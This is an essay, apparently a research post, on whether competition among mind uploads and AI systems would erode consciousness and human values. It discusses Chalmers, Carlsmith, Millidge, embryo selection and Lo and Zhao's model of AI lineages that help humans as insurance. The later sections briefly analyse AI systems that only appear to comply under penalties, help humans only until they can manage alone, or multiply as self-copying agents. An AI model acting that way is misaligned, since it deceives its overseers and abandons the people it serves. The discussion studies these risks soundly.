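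*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 rival views of consciousness with 206 indicators, and weights each view by how plausible a small group of experts found it. The evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and on some of the 13 views it counted in favour. The evidence against consciousness was much stronger for ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, while the evidence for chickens strongly supported consciousness. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2024, and a module cut out of an uploaded human would be different again.

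Bostrom's scenario works only if a whole human mind stays conscious as software, while some more efficient arrangement of the same abilities is not conscious. If consciousness requires living tissue or special hardware, uploads have none to lose, and if it comes with every system that can do a person's work, competition cannot remove it.

### Why a faithful copy is safer than a redesigned mind

An argument in Chalmers's paper supports the first half of that position. It concerns "qualia", the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Suppose a silicon duplicate of a person, with the same functional organisation, had no experience. Surgeons could in principle turn the person into the duplicate by replacing neurons one at a time with chips that did the same job as the neurons they replaced. The person's experience would have to disappear during this process.

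If experience disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, and putting the neuron back would restore it. Chalmers thinks this would require a jump unlike anything else in the laws of nature. If experience disappeared gradually, a patient halfway through would have faded experiences. Chalmers imagines such a patient, Joe, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red uniforms, as he would have before the operation, but he experiences a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge. Joe is conscious and reasons perfectly well, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that Joe's experience would not fade, and that the duplicate would be conscious too.

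The philosopher John Searle described the operation differently, imagining a patient who realises that he is going blind but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers answers that a new belief such as "I can't see anything" would have to show up somewhere in the patient's brain, yet every component is still doing what it did before. This is a good reply to Searle, but it does not force anyone to reject the case of Joe. A supporter of integrated information theory can accept that a person's reports might not match their experiences in this way. Chalmers himself says that his argument makes its conclusion plausible but does not prove it.

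Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, raises a more practical doubt in *Consciousness and Competition*, a Forethought interview. Brains use the molecule ATP to carry energy, and the rest of the brain may depend on its exact properties. Swapping it for something else might require redesigning the whole system, so gradual replacement may be physically impossible. Andreas Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if only neurons and similar cells could realise the organisation it describes. Carlsmith does not conclude that biology is special, and thinks people are much too quick to do so. But he takes seriously the old objection that simulating a brain may not produce consciousness, just as simulating a rainstorm makes nobody wet.

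Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to systems that share a person's functional organisation in fine detail. Chalmers gives everyday examples of experience fading, such as falling asleep, and notes that the person's functioning changes too. Outsourcing also changes functioning at every step. A hired language module need not work like the part of the mind it replaces, so the argument does not imply that the customer's experience would survive the replacement. The argument could apply to an upload when it is first scanned but no longer apply once it has replaced three or four modules.

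### Would competition find the unconscious systems?

Bostrom sees a possible obstacle to his own scenario. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit a particular executive module. Standard parts would then work badly, and the most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind. He refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who explained in 1937 that companies employ staff instead of buying every task on the market because finding a supplier, agreeing a price and checking the work all take time and money. A mind might do its own arithmetic for the same reason. Hanson's point that ordinary human habits are more useful than they look also suggests that taking minds apart would be harder than it sounds.

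But Bostrom suspects that human minds may be the best design only within the limits of biology. Software could copy its best module or send large amounts of data directly to another program, which brains cannot do. Even if Coase's reasoning applied, it would preserve large minds but not necessarily conscious ones, because a human-sized system might still have an inhuman design.

If staying whole slowed an upload's growth by even 2%, whole minds would still lose their majority, though more slowly than the leisure-takers did in the two-type example. Consciousness could also disappear if it made no difference to an upload's work. Selection would then neither remove it nor protect it, and a redesign for some other purpose might destroy it by accident.

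Competition may not need to take uploads apart. Where AI systems with no human ancestor already do the work more cheaply, they could fill the economy directly. Carlsmith expects biological brains to end up performing a very small fraction of a mature civilization's computation. Most activity in such a world would then take place in these AI systems, and Chalmers's argument gives no direct reason to think that they are conscious.

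### Carlsmith's reason for hope

Carlsmith suggests that experience might survive even among growth-maximisers, because a capable agent has to model the world, including its own place in it, and keep track of its own internal states. If consciousness comes with that kind of self-modelling, almost any agent that competes successfully will have some. Consciousness presumably evolved in people because it helped them solve certain problems, and AI systems face many of the same problems.

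He is unsure, and explains why with an analogy to flight. A machine with flapping wings probably won't fly if its builder doesn't understand flight and can never check whether it works. An AI with many features that accompany consciousness in humans might likewise lack the one that matters. The analogy is imperfect because developers train AI to solve problems, not merely to resemble a brain. But there may be several ways to solve those problems, just as an animal can fly without feathers, and consciousness may come only with the human way. Consciousness may also be a by-product that never helped anyone survive, in which case there would be no reason to expect competition to produce it again.

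Carlsmith also considers the view that there is no deep fact about whether a system is conscious. Biologists can know everything about how a self-copying computer pattern works and still disagree about whether to call it alive. If consciousness is similar, there would be no further fact about whether the modules were conscious for anyone to get wrong, though people would still have to decide which systems deserved their concern. Carlsmith gives this view some credence but cannot bring himself to believe it, because his own experience seems to him too real to be a matter of classification.

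The self-modelling argument is much stronger for agents than for modules. An agent that negotiates, plans for years and defends its property probably needs a detailed model of itself, but a module that translates contracts may not. An economy might need relatively few agents and enormous numbers of modules, in which case competition would leave some conscious minds in charge of a mostly unconscious workforce. That would be a much smaller loss than Bostrom's uninhabited society, provided that the workforce served those minds.

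### Why nobody might notice

The successors of uploads would inherit human language, including ways of saying that they are happy, tired or in pain, and would have reasons to keep using it. Customers may prefer to deal with someone who claims to enjoy the work, so the makers of language modules would keep supplying the right phrases whether or not anyone felt anything. Shiller and colleagues warn that human-like behaviour in AI models may have a very different explanation from the same behaviour in people. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) also denies that sophisticated self-description is sufficient evidence of consciousness.

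Carlsmith imagines aliens who have never met a human but who have a word, "Blargle", and puzzle over it exactly as philosophers puzzle over consciousness. He would conclude that they were very probably conscious, because they came to this puzzle without learning it from us. The descendants of uploads could not provide the same evidence, because they would have learned the word "consciousness" from us. Researchers could try to raise some new minds without exposing them to human talk about experience, and see whether they began to talk about it on their own. But that would be slow and expensive, and a firm would gain little by paying for it.

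Carlsmith hopes that researchers will learn to check whether an AI's reports match what it believes, but this would help only up to a point, because a sincere belief can be false. Chalmers discusses people with blindness denial, who believe they can see when they probably have no visual experience. He sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is not. An upload that had handed the monitoring of its mental states to a module might be closer to these patients than to Joe, since any reassurance about its experience would come from the module. A steward that relied on such successors' reports would be told that they were well even if they had no conscious experience.

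Theories of consciousness are tested by how well they explain consciousness in humans. More capable AI will not settle which theory is right, according to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025). Testing them depends on people who can compare what they feel with what instruments record in their brains, and it would be much easier before such people become a tiny minority.

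## Would enhanced humans be selected in the same way?

Traits that lead biological people to have more children can spread by selection, as among uploads. This selection is slow, and at present it doesn't favour people much like the growth-maximisers of an upload economy. Traits can also spread because parents choose them for their children, or because workers alter themselves to please employers. A trait could reach nearly everyone that way within a generation or two, even if people with it had no more children than anyone else.

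### How slow is selection through family size?

In the two-type upload example, the ratio of growth-maximisers to leisure-takers rose by about 15 percent each month. Suppose biological growth-maximisers had the same advantage per generation, meaning 15 percent more surviving children, and that every child was the same type as its parents. Starting from one person in a thousand, they would reach half the population after about 50 generations. At 30 years per generation, that would take about 1,500 years, compared with about 50 months for the uploads.

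Real children do not take after their parents exactly. If about 13 percent of the growth-maximisers' children grew up wanting something else, the type would lose its whole advantage and could spread only by converting others. Human parents have no saved state to restart from. Each passes on a shuffled half of their genes, and other people then influence the child for 20 years. Bostrom notes that cloning would avoid the shuffling, and that parents might one day scan every embryo for unwanted mutations. But other people would still influence a clone as it grew up.

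An advantage of 15 percent is also very large by the standards of human evolution. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in and around Europe over the past 18,000 years. It looked for genetic variants that had become steadily more or less common, beyond what migration and chance could explain, and found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome. Outside one group of immune genes, the typical advantage was 0.86 percent and the largest was 4.3 percent. A variant with the typical advantage would take roughly 800 generations, or 24,000 years, to rise from a frequency of one in a thousand to one half.

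### What selection favours today

*Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) measured selection in a living population. The study gave 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975 a genetic score for education, which added up the tiny effects of about 620,000 variants, as estimated from about 279,000 people outside Iceland. The score explained less than 4 percent of the variation in schooling, but it also predicted family size. Women who scored one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children, against an average of 2.84, and men had 0.054 fewer. The gap disappeared when the analysis excluded children born to women aged 21 or under and men aged 22 or under. High scorers also had fewer children than low scorers with the same amount of schooling, so years spent at university cannot fully explain the gap.

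As a result, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, it would take a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation. Because the score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, Kong and colleagues estimate that the full genetic component may be falling nearly three times as fast, which might lower IQ by 0.3 points per decade. But measured IQ rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, ten times as fast as that estimated decline, and many researchers attribute the rise to changes in people's environment.

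The pattern is similar in the United States. In *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024) compared 68 genetic scores with family size among 8,827 white Americans. They used the participants' numbers of siblings and grandchildren to estimate selection one generation earlier and later. In all three generations, scores associated with more education tended to be associated with fewer children. They estimated that selection lowered cognitive performance by the equivalent of about 0.6 IQ points per generation, though they say this figure "can only be considered a guess". Education, IQ and life expectancy all rose over the same period, and they conclude that environmental change has had a much stronger effect than selection.

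One explanation is that people who could earn more by working give up more income to raise children, so they have fewer. This theory predicts that selection should be stronger among parents who are poor, unmarried, young or less educated, but Hugh-Jones and Edwards found clear support only for the first two. Even so, the theory suggests a large difference between biological people and uploads. Hard work helps an upload to multiply, but a demanding career leaves a biological person less time for a large family. In Iceland and the United States, selection seems to be acting weakly against some of the traits that would help an upload to multiply.

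Wealth has not always gone with smaller families. The review *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* describes about 15,000 Englishmen's wills from the sixteenth to the twentieth century, in which the richest men left nearly twice as many children. Around the world, the link between income and family size generally turned negative as countries industrialised.

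Selection can even favour different traits in men and women. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, used population records for people born between 1925 and 1977. Women with only primary education had 0.4 more children on average than women with degrees. Among men born since the 1950s, those with more education tended to have more children, although missing records of fatherhood may exaggerate this. Societies change so much in a century or two that selection seems unlikely to favour any trait steadily for 1,500 years.

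### Could large families take over anyway?

The tendency to have many children is itself partly heritable, and selection for it should not depend on what happens to schooling or income. Caplan is one of many people who expect selection to rescue the world from a long fall in population, according to Hanson on Overcoming Bias. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, tried to put numbers on the idea. For countries where birth rates have already fallen, they replaced the United Nations' assumption that fertility settles around a long-term average with a standard equation from animal and plant breeding:

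change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average family size as the children experience it. θ is always larger than f when family sizes differ. If one woman has one child and another has three, f is 2, but three of the four children come from a family of three, so θ is 2.5. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in fertility due to genes. Collins and Page set it at 0.3, in the middle of most estimates.

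Their model gives a world fertility rate of 2.21 children per woman in 2100 instead of 1.82, and a population of 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. The figures are higher because, with the spread of family sizes they assume, θ is always one more than f, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation whatever its starting level.

Recent history counts against that prediction. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) reports that where women's lifetime birth rates have fallen to low levels, they have not recovered. The heritability used in the prediction may also be too high. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites a study of birth intervals that put it at about 0.15, which would halve the predicted rise. Collins and Page acknowledged that cultural change could speed up or slow the increase. One of them later told Hanson on Overcoming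 Bias that it was fair to ask whether fertility would return to replacement level at all, and that the interaction with culture needed more research.

A group with large families can still shrink if too many of its children choose smaller ones. Suppose its women have 1.25 daughters each, well above replacement, but only three-quarters of the daughters want families as large as their mothers'. Each generation of such women is then 94 percent as large as the last (1.25 × 0.75), unless outsiders join. Mothers and daughters would still closely resemble each other in the family size they want, so a researcher who measured only that resemblance might wrongly predict growth. The group's typical family size can also change. Religious Americans have more children than secular ones, but family size has been falling at about the same pace in both groups.

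Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, reach the opposite conclusion with a model in which parents make an effort to pass on their traditions. Communities that have many children and keep most of them as members become a larger share of the population, until the total population grows. But the result depends on how the model groups people. It predicts growth over ten generations when Americans are grouped by religion, but decline when they are grouped by race.

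If Galiani and Sosa are right, the winners will mostly be religious communities, many of which keep a weekly day of rest and spend much time on worship and family. Their success would change the world's culture, but it would look nothing like All-Work-And-No-Fun. The genes involved don't suggest a single-minded drive to multiply either. *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (2023) used data on 785,604 people and found 43 places in the genome linked to childlessness or number of children. These places involve things like the timing of puberty and menopause, sex hormones and endometriosis.

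### Choosing children's traits

Parents can change a genetic score much faster by choosing among embryos. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), tests their DNA and transfers the one the parents prefer. Embryos from the same couple typically differ by about 0.7 population standard deviations in a score like Kong's, so the highest-scoring of five would be about 0.8 standard deviations above the couple's average. If every couple in Iceland chose this way, the average score would rise in one generation by as much as it would fall in 800 years at the rate Kong and colleagues measured.

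The effect on the children would be modest. In the Icelandic sample, a score one standard deviation higher went with 3.8 more IQ points, which implies a gain of about three points. The true figure is probably lower, because the score partly reflects the homes that high-scoring parents provide. Companies already sell genetic scores for embryos to IVF patients, but the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 that such screening was not ready for clinical use. Editing embryos could eventually do more, since parents would not be limited to the variants they carry. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018 and went to prison for the work. Most countries with laws on the subject forbid the practice.

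Whether these choices turn into a race depends on the trait. Resistance to malaria is worth having even if everyone else has it, but a high rank in an entrance exam is valuable only because other people rank lower. If every couple pays for three extra points to get a child into a good university, the same children get in as before, although all the parents have paid for IVF. Intelligence is a mixed case, because cleverer people may also cure diseases and write better books, and those benefits remain when everyone is cleverer.

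The philosopher Robert Sparrow describes a further problem in *Yesterday's Child* (2019). If editing improves quickly, each year's children will have better genes than the previous year's, and a child with the best available enhancements will be out of date by the time they look for a job. Sparrow worries that this would harm people's sense of themselves, because they would resemble products replaced by a newer model. An upload could install the latest version, but a biological person could not easily catch up because most edits have to be made before birth.

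How bad this would be depends on how fast enhancements improve. IQ scores rose during the twentieth century, so that people scored about nine points higher than those 30 years older. This did not make 50-year-olds unemployable, because experience counts for a lot and many tasks do not resemble IQ tests. Sparrow's worry would apply only if progress were much faster than that, or if enhancements mattered more than experience.

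Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan argue for deliberate modification in *Breaking Evolution's Chains* (2011). Natural selection cannot plan ahead, and it barely acts on what happens to people after they have finished reproducing. It also spreads a useful gene only when carriers leave more descendants than other people, while a clinic could offer the gene to everyone. Selection can even favour a gene that causes discomfort, which no sensible parent today would choose without a very good reason. In the ancient DNA, Akbari and colleagues found that the main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease rose from almost nothing to a frequency of about 20 percent in the last 4,000 years, presumably because it protected people against some infection.

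Powell and Buchanan argue persuasively that unguided evolution deserves no special trust. But even parents who plan carefully are each planning for their own child rather than for the population. Millions of well-informed choices can therefore produce a result that none of the parents wanted, particularly when an enhancement is useful because it puts a child ahead of others.

### A drug that replaces an hour of sleep

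Suppose two equally able lawyers want the same promotion, which will go to whoever does more useful work. Each sleeps eight hours, works eight and has eight free. Staying later would gain them nothing, because they make too many mistakes when tired. Then a new drug, with no side effects, cuts the sleep they need to seven hours and lets them concentrate for ten. Each values the promotion as much as five extra free hours a day, so an even chance of it is worth 2.5 hours a day.

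If only one of them takes the drug, she can work a few minutes longer than her rival, win the promotion and still have almost nine hours free. So her rival takes it too and works a little longer than she does. They keep outdoing each other until both reach the ten-hour limit.

| | Free hours | Chance of promotion | Total value, in free hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither takes the drug | 8 | 50% | 10.5 |
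| Both take it and work ten hours | 7 | 50% | 9.5 |
| One keeps taking it but goes back to eight hours' work | 9 | 0% | 9 |
| One gives it up | 8 | 0% | 8 |

The last two rows show the value to the lawyer who drops out. Both lawyers would be better off if the drug did not exist, but neither can gain by giving it up alone. Tiredness had limited their competition, and the drug raised that limit by more than the hour it saved.

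The outcome depends on how much the lawyers value the promotion. If each lawyer valued it at less than four free hours, at least one would do better to take the drug, go home after eight hours and enjoy an extra hour in the evening. The lawyers' clients also get a quarter more work, which may have some value. Existing stimulants are much less tempting because they mostly postpone sleep instead of replacing it.

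The lawyers in this case still want what they wanted before. They like their evenings, know they have lost an hour, and would both vote for a rule against working more than eight hours. After selection, an upload population would contain few people who felt the loss. The lawyers can also stop taking the drug, whereas a child whose parents had edited away its need for sleep could not undo the edit, and would enter a job market where employers expected the extra hours.

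### When parents choose motives

The upload argument carries over most fully if parents can choose what their children will want. A couple who expected fierce competition might pick an embryo likely to grow into someone who enjoys work and gets bored on holiday. If most couples did so, the taste for leisure could fade in a few generations instead of 50, and the grandchildren would not miss it. The change could continue even if ambitious people had fewer children than others, as long as each new set of parents made the same choice.

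That condition gives biological people some protection that uploads lack. A trait that spreads through parental choice stops spreading when parents stop choosing it, whereas a growth-maximising upload multiplies whether or not anyone else approves. Many parents want their children to be happy as well as successful, and they would have about 20 years between generations to see how the last choices turned out. Competition could still make them choose against their own wishes, as it did the two lawyers.

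Enhancement could also affect what happens once uploading begins. Fertility selection would hardly have started by then, unless uploading is many centuries away. But if parents chose ambition for their children for a generation or two, there might be many more people who would want to fill the world with copies of themselves. In the two-type example, a tenfold increase in their initial share would make them the majority about 17 months sooner.

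## Does competition destroy values or produce them?

In the two-type example, leisure becomes rarer only because it slows copying. If everything that slows copying becomes rarer in the same way, enough competition would eventually remove whatever people care about that does not help them win. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) is the best-known statement of this claim. The essay takes the name Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

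Alexander imagines rats that reach an island full of food. They have time for art until there are as many rats as the island can feed. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, until no rat makes art any more. A sect that tried to revive it would soon go extinct. Alexander sees the same pattern wherever competitors can trade something they value for a better chance of winning. Those who make the trade prosper, and the others copy them or disappear, until the thing they valued is gone and nobody is further ahead than before.

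Countries in an arms race, another of the essay's examples, know what they are losing and would gladly agree to stop, like the two lawyers who took the sleep drug. The surviving rats would have no reason to agree to this, because none of them would miss art. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that the essay seems to assume people are completely selfish, and suggests that niceness could win if they were only 95 percent selfish. That may be right about arms races, where a few generous people can start to enforce a rule. It applies less well to the rats, because selection can also work against generosity.

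Alexander gives four reasons why life is not already like this. Resources are sometimes plentiful, bodies have limits (even slaves must eat and sleep to be able to work), firms and politicians have to please customers, workers and voters, and people coordinate through laws and customs. He expects technology to weaken the first three. For example, a coffee grower who needs pickers must offer wages they will accept, but no longer has to once a robot can pick the coffee.

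### What replicators lose when they no longer need it

The simplest evidence is a test-tube experiment from the 1960s. The biologist Sol Spiegelman mixed RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, with raw materials and the enzyme that copies this RNA. His group let the RNA multiply, moved a little of it to a fresh tube and repeated this 74 times. Strands that copied faster made up more of each new sample. In nature the virus needs three genes to make its protein coat, among other things, but in the tube those genes only slowed copying. The final RNA had lost all three but kept the site that the copying enzyme recognises, according to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*.

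The RNA lost at least 85 percent of its length, though accounts differ on the figures. *Viruses and Evolution* reports that it shrank from 4,217 nucleotides, the units of RNA, to 218, while *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* reports a fall from 3,300 to 470. The shortened RNA multiplied 15 times as fast as its ancestor, according to *Protein engineering*.

Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, expects something similar to happen to people. Fish in dark caves lose their eyes, and Sotala thinks minds will lose many of the traits that make them human once technology removes the constraints that made those traits useful. The RNA did not shed everything, however. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that it could not copy itself, so only mutants that the enzyme still recognised could survive. When Spiegelman's group added ethidium bromide,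 a chemical that hinders copying, the RNA gained three mutations within 25 transfers and became more resistant. The experiments show how thoroughly selection can remove what is useless in a particular environment, but not which human traits would be useless to an upload.

Bacteria lose functions too. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from almost identical ancestors, which researchers have kept growing on glucose for tens of thousands of generations. Within the first 2,000, all twelve lost the ability to live on another sugar, ribose. Mutants without that ability were about 1 to 2 percent fitter. Many later losses occurred mainly in populations with high mutation rates, which suggests that selection had stopped preserving those functions rather than favoring their loss. Selection might one day stop preserving consciousness in the same way.

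Lenski's bacteria also gained new traits. After more than 30,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the flasks all along. Another split into two types that have coexisted for thousands of generations, partly because one feeds on the other's waste.

The ecologist Tom Ray saw both loss and new complexity in Tierra, a digital world he built around 1990, in which programs competed for memory and processor time. He wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions, but shorter ones copied faster and soon spread. Then parasites of only 45 instructions appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Some hosts evolved resistance, and others began to exploit the parasites. A reader of Sotala's essay commented that these programs had nothing to do except reproduce, so they had no values to lose. But the parasites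 support one step in Bostrom's story about outsourcing, since they prospered by dropping an ability that their neighbours still had.

Assadi's example, the spread of farming, is better evidence about people. Early European farmers seem to have been a few centimetres shorter than their genes would predict, which fits Assadi's account of their health. But we can learn little about happiness from bones, and farmers still danced, told stories and loved their children. Even if competition made their lives worse, it does not seem to have removed what people value.

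### Millidge's reply

Millidge agrees with Alexander that living things have mostly competed near the Malthusian limit, but draws a more hopeful conclusion. Millidge argues that this competition produced humans and everything they value, so a theory in which it destroys all value must be wrong somewhere.

Millidge argues that most human drives evolved because they helped. Animals that form friendships have someone to turn to in trouble. Play and curiosity lead them to explore and learn. Anger leads them to punish cheats, and envy makes it harder for one individual to become powerful enough to ignore the rest. Other mammals have similar drives, which suggests that they are not an accident of human history. Societies then turned these drives into ideals they could teach to children, such as honour, justice and charity, which helped larger groups cooperate. He includes liberalism among these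 ideals, because it let people with different beliefs work together, and liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

Millidge thinks that when selection relaxes, traits mostly drift at random and few of the results are ones anyone would value, so on this view art and love did not come from times of plenty.

He also doubts that competition makes everyone the same. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced the others. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for another, and each new species creates opportunities for others to eat it, live on it or use its waste. Selection favours rivals that specialise against a common type, so rare types often have an advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

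In the two-type example, an advantage of this kind could save the leisure-takers. Suppose they gain an extra 0.3 doublings a month when they are very rare, and this bonus falls linearly to zero as their share of the population rises to 100%. The bonus would cancel the growth-maximisers' lead of 0.2 when leisure-takers made up a third of the population, and their share would settle there. If the bonus never exceeded 0.2, they would dwindle as before. The bonus would also have to come from the leisure itself. If it came from an unusual skill, growth-maximisers could learn it and take over the work. Variety among plankton is therefore good evidence that an upload economy would contain many kinds of worker, but weak evidence that any of them would take leisure.

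Critics of Millidge's argument accept that competition can produce cooperation but doubt that it produces the kind people care about. Companies keep promises and protect their reputations, yet a world of only companies would be worthless. Someone who cooperates because it benefits them will stop when it no longer does, whereas a friend values the other person for their own sake. A clever enough agent could work out when to explore without enjoying play. And quite different feelings might have evolved to solve the same problems, just as crabs and mice walk on very different legs.

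These objections seem right. Human history shows that competition can produce love and play, but it is only one case, and any species able to ask the question would probably approve of its own values. Millidge thinks competition produces values like ours only under certain conditions.

### Would uploads meet his conditions?

The agents must have roughly similar power and something to gain from one another. They need to meet repeatedly, remember what happened and communicate. Cheating has to be possible, or there would be no need for values that discourage it. Finally, thinking must take time and effort. People learn not to steal partly because it would take too long to work out whether each theft would benefit them. An agent that could do the calculation instantly might not need the rule.

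Uploads would begin with similar abilities, so their power would depend mostly on numbers and hardware. A clan of a million could ignore a complaint from a lone upload. But Millidge points out that a clan stronger than any single rival may be much weaker than all its rivals together, and Hanson's thousand leading clans could band together against a bully. The clans would have much less reason to be fair to anyone too weak to join a coalition.

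Repeated dealings would also matter more between clans than between individuals. A copy that runs for an hour will never meet its customer again, but its clan will, and everyone will know the clan's record. The clan would therefore have good reason to keep its members honest, though those members might not like their customers.

If uploads could read each other's minds, cheating might become almost impossible. They might then cooperate far better than people do, but anger at cheats and pride in one's own honesty would serve little purpose. Millidge accepts that many human values might vanish from such a world, and is not sure this would be bad. Merging would go further, since two people who became one would not need to trust each other. He thinks it could also remove the difficulties of coordination that kept empires small, and so produce enormous minds. These minds could get a kind of cancer,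 in which parts of them started multiplying for their own benefit. A mind that grew by persuading others to join would at least need values that appealed to them.

Uploads could think much faster than people and run extra copies to study a deal, so calculation would be easier. But the other side could do the same, and predicting a rival who is also calculating might remain hard enough for simple rules to survive.

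Copying is the hardest feature to fit into Millidge's account. Love between parents and children evolved in animals whose young die without care, but an upload who wants another worker needs only the hardware to run a copy. Play helps young animals learn, but a copy starts with everything the original has learned. Parental love and play would therefore lose much of their original use, though trust between clans may well survive because clans would still need it.

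### Helping as insurance

Even if cooperation survives, it may not include those who have little to offer. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to ask when selection would favour AI systems that help humans even when doing so puts the systems at a disadvantage. The helpers need some benefit that their rivals do not get. A healthier or richer human population is not enough, because it benefits every AI lineage, including those that did not help.

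In the model, that advantage is insurance. Copies of one AI share software and equipment, so a single failure, or shock, can stop them all. Each training and deployment cycle has a probability p of a shock. In a normal cycle, a copy that helps humans gives up a fraction c of its growth. After a shock, copies need repair, and humans try to repair those that helped. They repair a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. A lineage can also do some repairs itself, and a is its repair capacity divided by that of humans.

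A lineage that never helps grows fastest for as long as nothing goes wrong. But if humans repair only helpful copies and it cannot repair itself, the first shock will wipe it out. Since growth compounds, what matters in the long run is the average of the logarithm of growth, which counts a near-total loss very heavily. If s is more than one half and humans offer no rewards in normal times, selection favours a lineage in which this share of copies helps:

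share that helps = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

A result below zero means that none help, and a result above one means that all do. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts for repairs that reach selfish copies by mistake, and the third subtracts for the lineage's ability to repair itself. If shocks come in 5 percent of cycles and helping costs 10 percent of growth, the formula gives these results:

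| Accuracy of human repairs (s) | AI's own repair capacity, relative to humans' (a) | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 25% | 26% |
| 80% | 25% | 0 |

With these numbers, helping disappears if humans direct their repairs with less than about 74 percent accuracy, even when the AI cannot repair itself at all. It also disappears once the AI's own repair capacity reaches about 53 percent of the humans' capacity, no matter how accurately humans direct their repairs.

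Lo and Zhao describe several ways a lineage could cross these thresholds. It could put resources into repairing itself. Once this protects it better than using the same resources to help humans, selection eliminates the help. The AI population could grow while the repair work humans do stays fixed, leaving each system with so little that it hardly matters. And people may stop checking which systems have helped, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits.

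Humans can also give helpful systems an advantage by restricting selfish ones, although harsh penalties may favour systems that only appear to comply. If humans later lifted the restrictions and repaired helpful and selfish systems alike, helpfulness would decline. Suppose that helping reduces growth by 5 percent per AI cycle, shocks are rare and there are 50 cycles in a human generation. After one generation, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to a selfish one would be about 8 percent of what it was at the start.

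AI may help humans and still not help enough for them to survive. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of assumptions for AI that could not repair itself, and in only 2.4 percent did selection favour enough help to sustain the human population. When humans also gave targeted rewards in normal times, equal to 20 percent of a copy's usual growth, the figure rose to 36.4 percent. These percentages are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities, because nobody knows how often shocks would happen or how much an AI would give up by helping. In the model, an AI population that relies completely on human repairs cannot drive humans to extinction, because it becomes less able to recover from shocks as humans decline.

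In the model, selection can favour helping even if the AI has no kindness or foresight. This is not evidence that present systems are in this position. The model also leaves out deliberate planning, and an AI that can plan might help only until it could manage alone.

### Is AI development already a contest of this kind?

AI development today is some way from an open Malthusian contest. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can do it, and they have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible designs. Most smaller developers borrow heavily from the leaders. If this continues, the first superintelligent AI will probably descend from a model that people already use, and its values will depend more on how its developers trained it than on which of many random designs multiplied fastest.

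This is a good reason not to treat today's AI systems like Spiegelman's RNA, but it applies better to training than to copying. Lo and Zhao note that in September 2026 OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. Customers and companies already decide which models run in large numbers, and a harsher contest could begin if people gave self-copying agents money and released them on the internet. Uploads, like AI models, could be expensive to create and cheap to copy. Scanning a brain might be slow, but a single scan would be enough to start a clan.

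### What carries over to uploads

A clan of uploads would resemble one of Lo and Zhao's lineages because its members would inherit almost the same dispositions and a single software flaw or power failure could stop them all. The clan would therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with anyone who could restart it.

Those people might not be biological humans, who would think roughly a thousand times more slowly than the uploads in Hanson's forecast. A large clan could keep backups in many places and train its own repair crews, which would bring it closer to the point where it no longer benefits from helping outsiders. But it might still rely on other clans for electricity or new chips, and would then have a reason to help them.

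Close coordination would make help for outsiders more fragile. The formula assumes each copy decides independently, so a lineage can have both helpful and selfish members. When all copies act as one, as they might in Shulman's superorganisms, Lo and Zhao find that selection favours either complete helpfulness or none, except when the two grow equally fast. With perfectly accurate repairs and the same costs and risks as in the table, helping would end once the clan's own repair capacity reached about 16 percent of the outsiders', instead of 53 percent.

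This kind of insurance also rewards a clan only for what outsiders want from it. A clan might maintain a city's hospitals for generations to be sure of help after a disaster, while its own members gave up every holiday.

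## Could people who value more than growth keep up without a steward?

People who want holidays could try to keep up by postponing them. In the two-type example, growth-maximisers pull ahead only because leisure-takers spend a fifth of their spare income on leisure. If the leisure-takers spent that fifth on copies too, both types would double every month, and growth-maximisers would remain about one in a thousand. If there were still room to grow after 100 months, the leisure-takers would have about a million times as much as if they had taken leisure all along, and they could then start to enjoy it.

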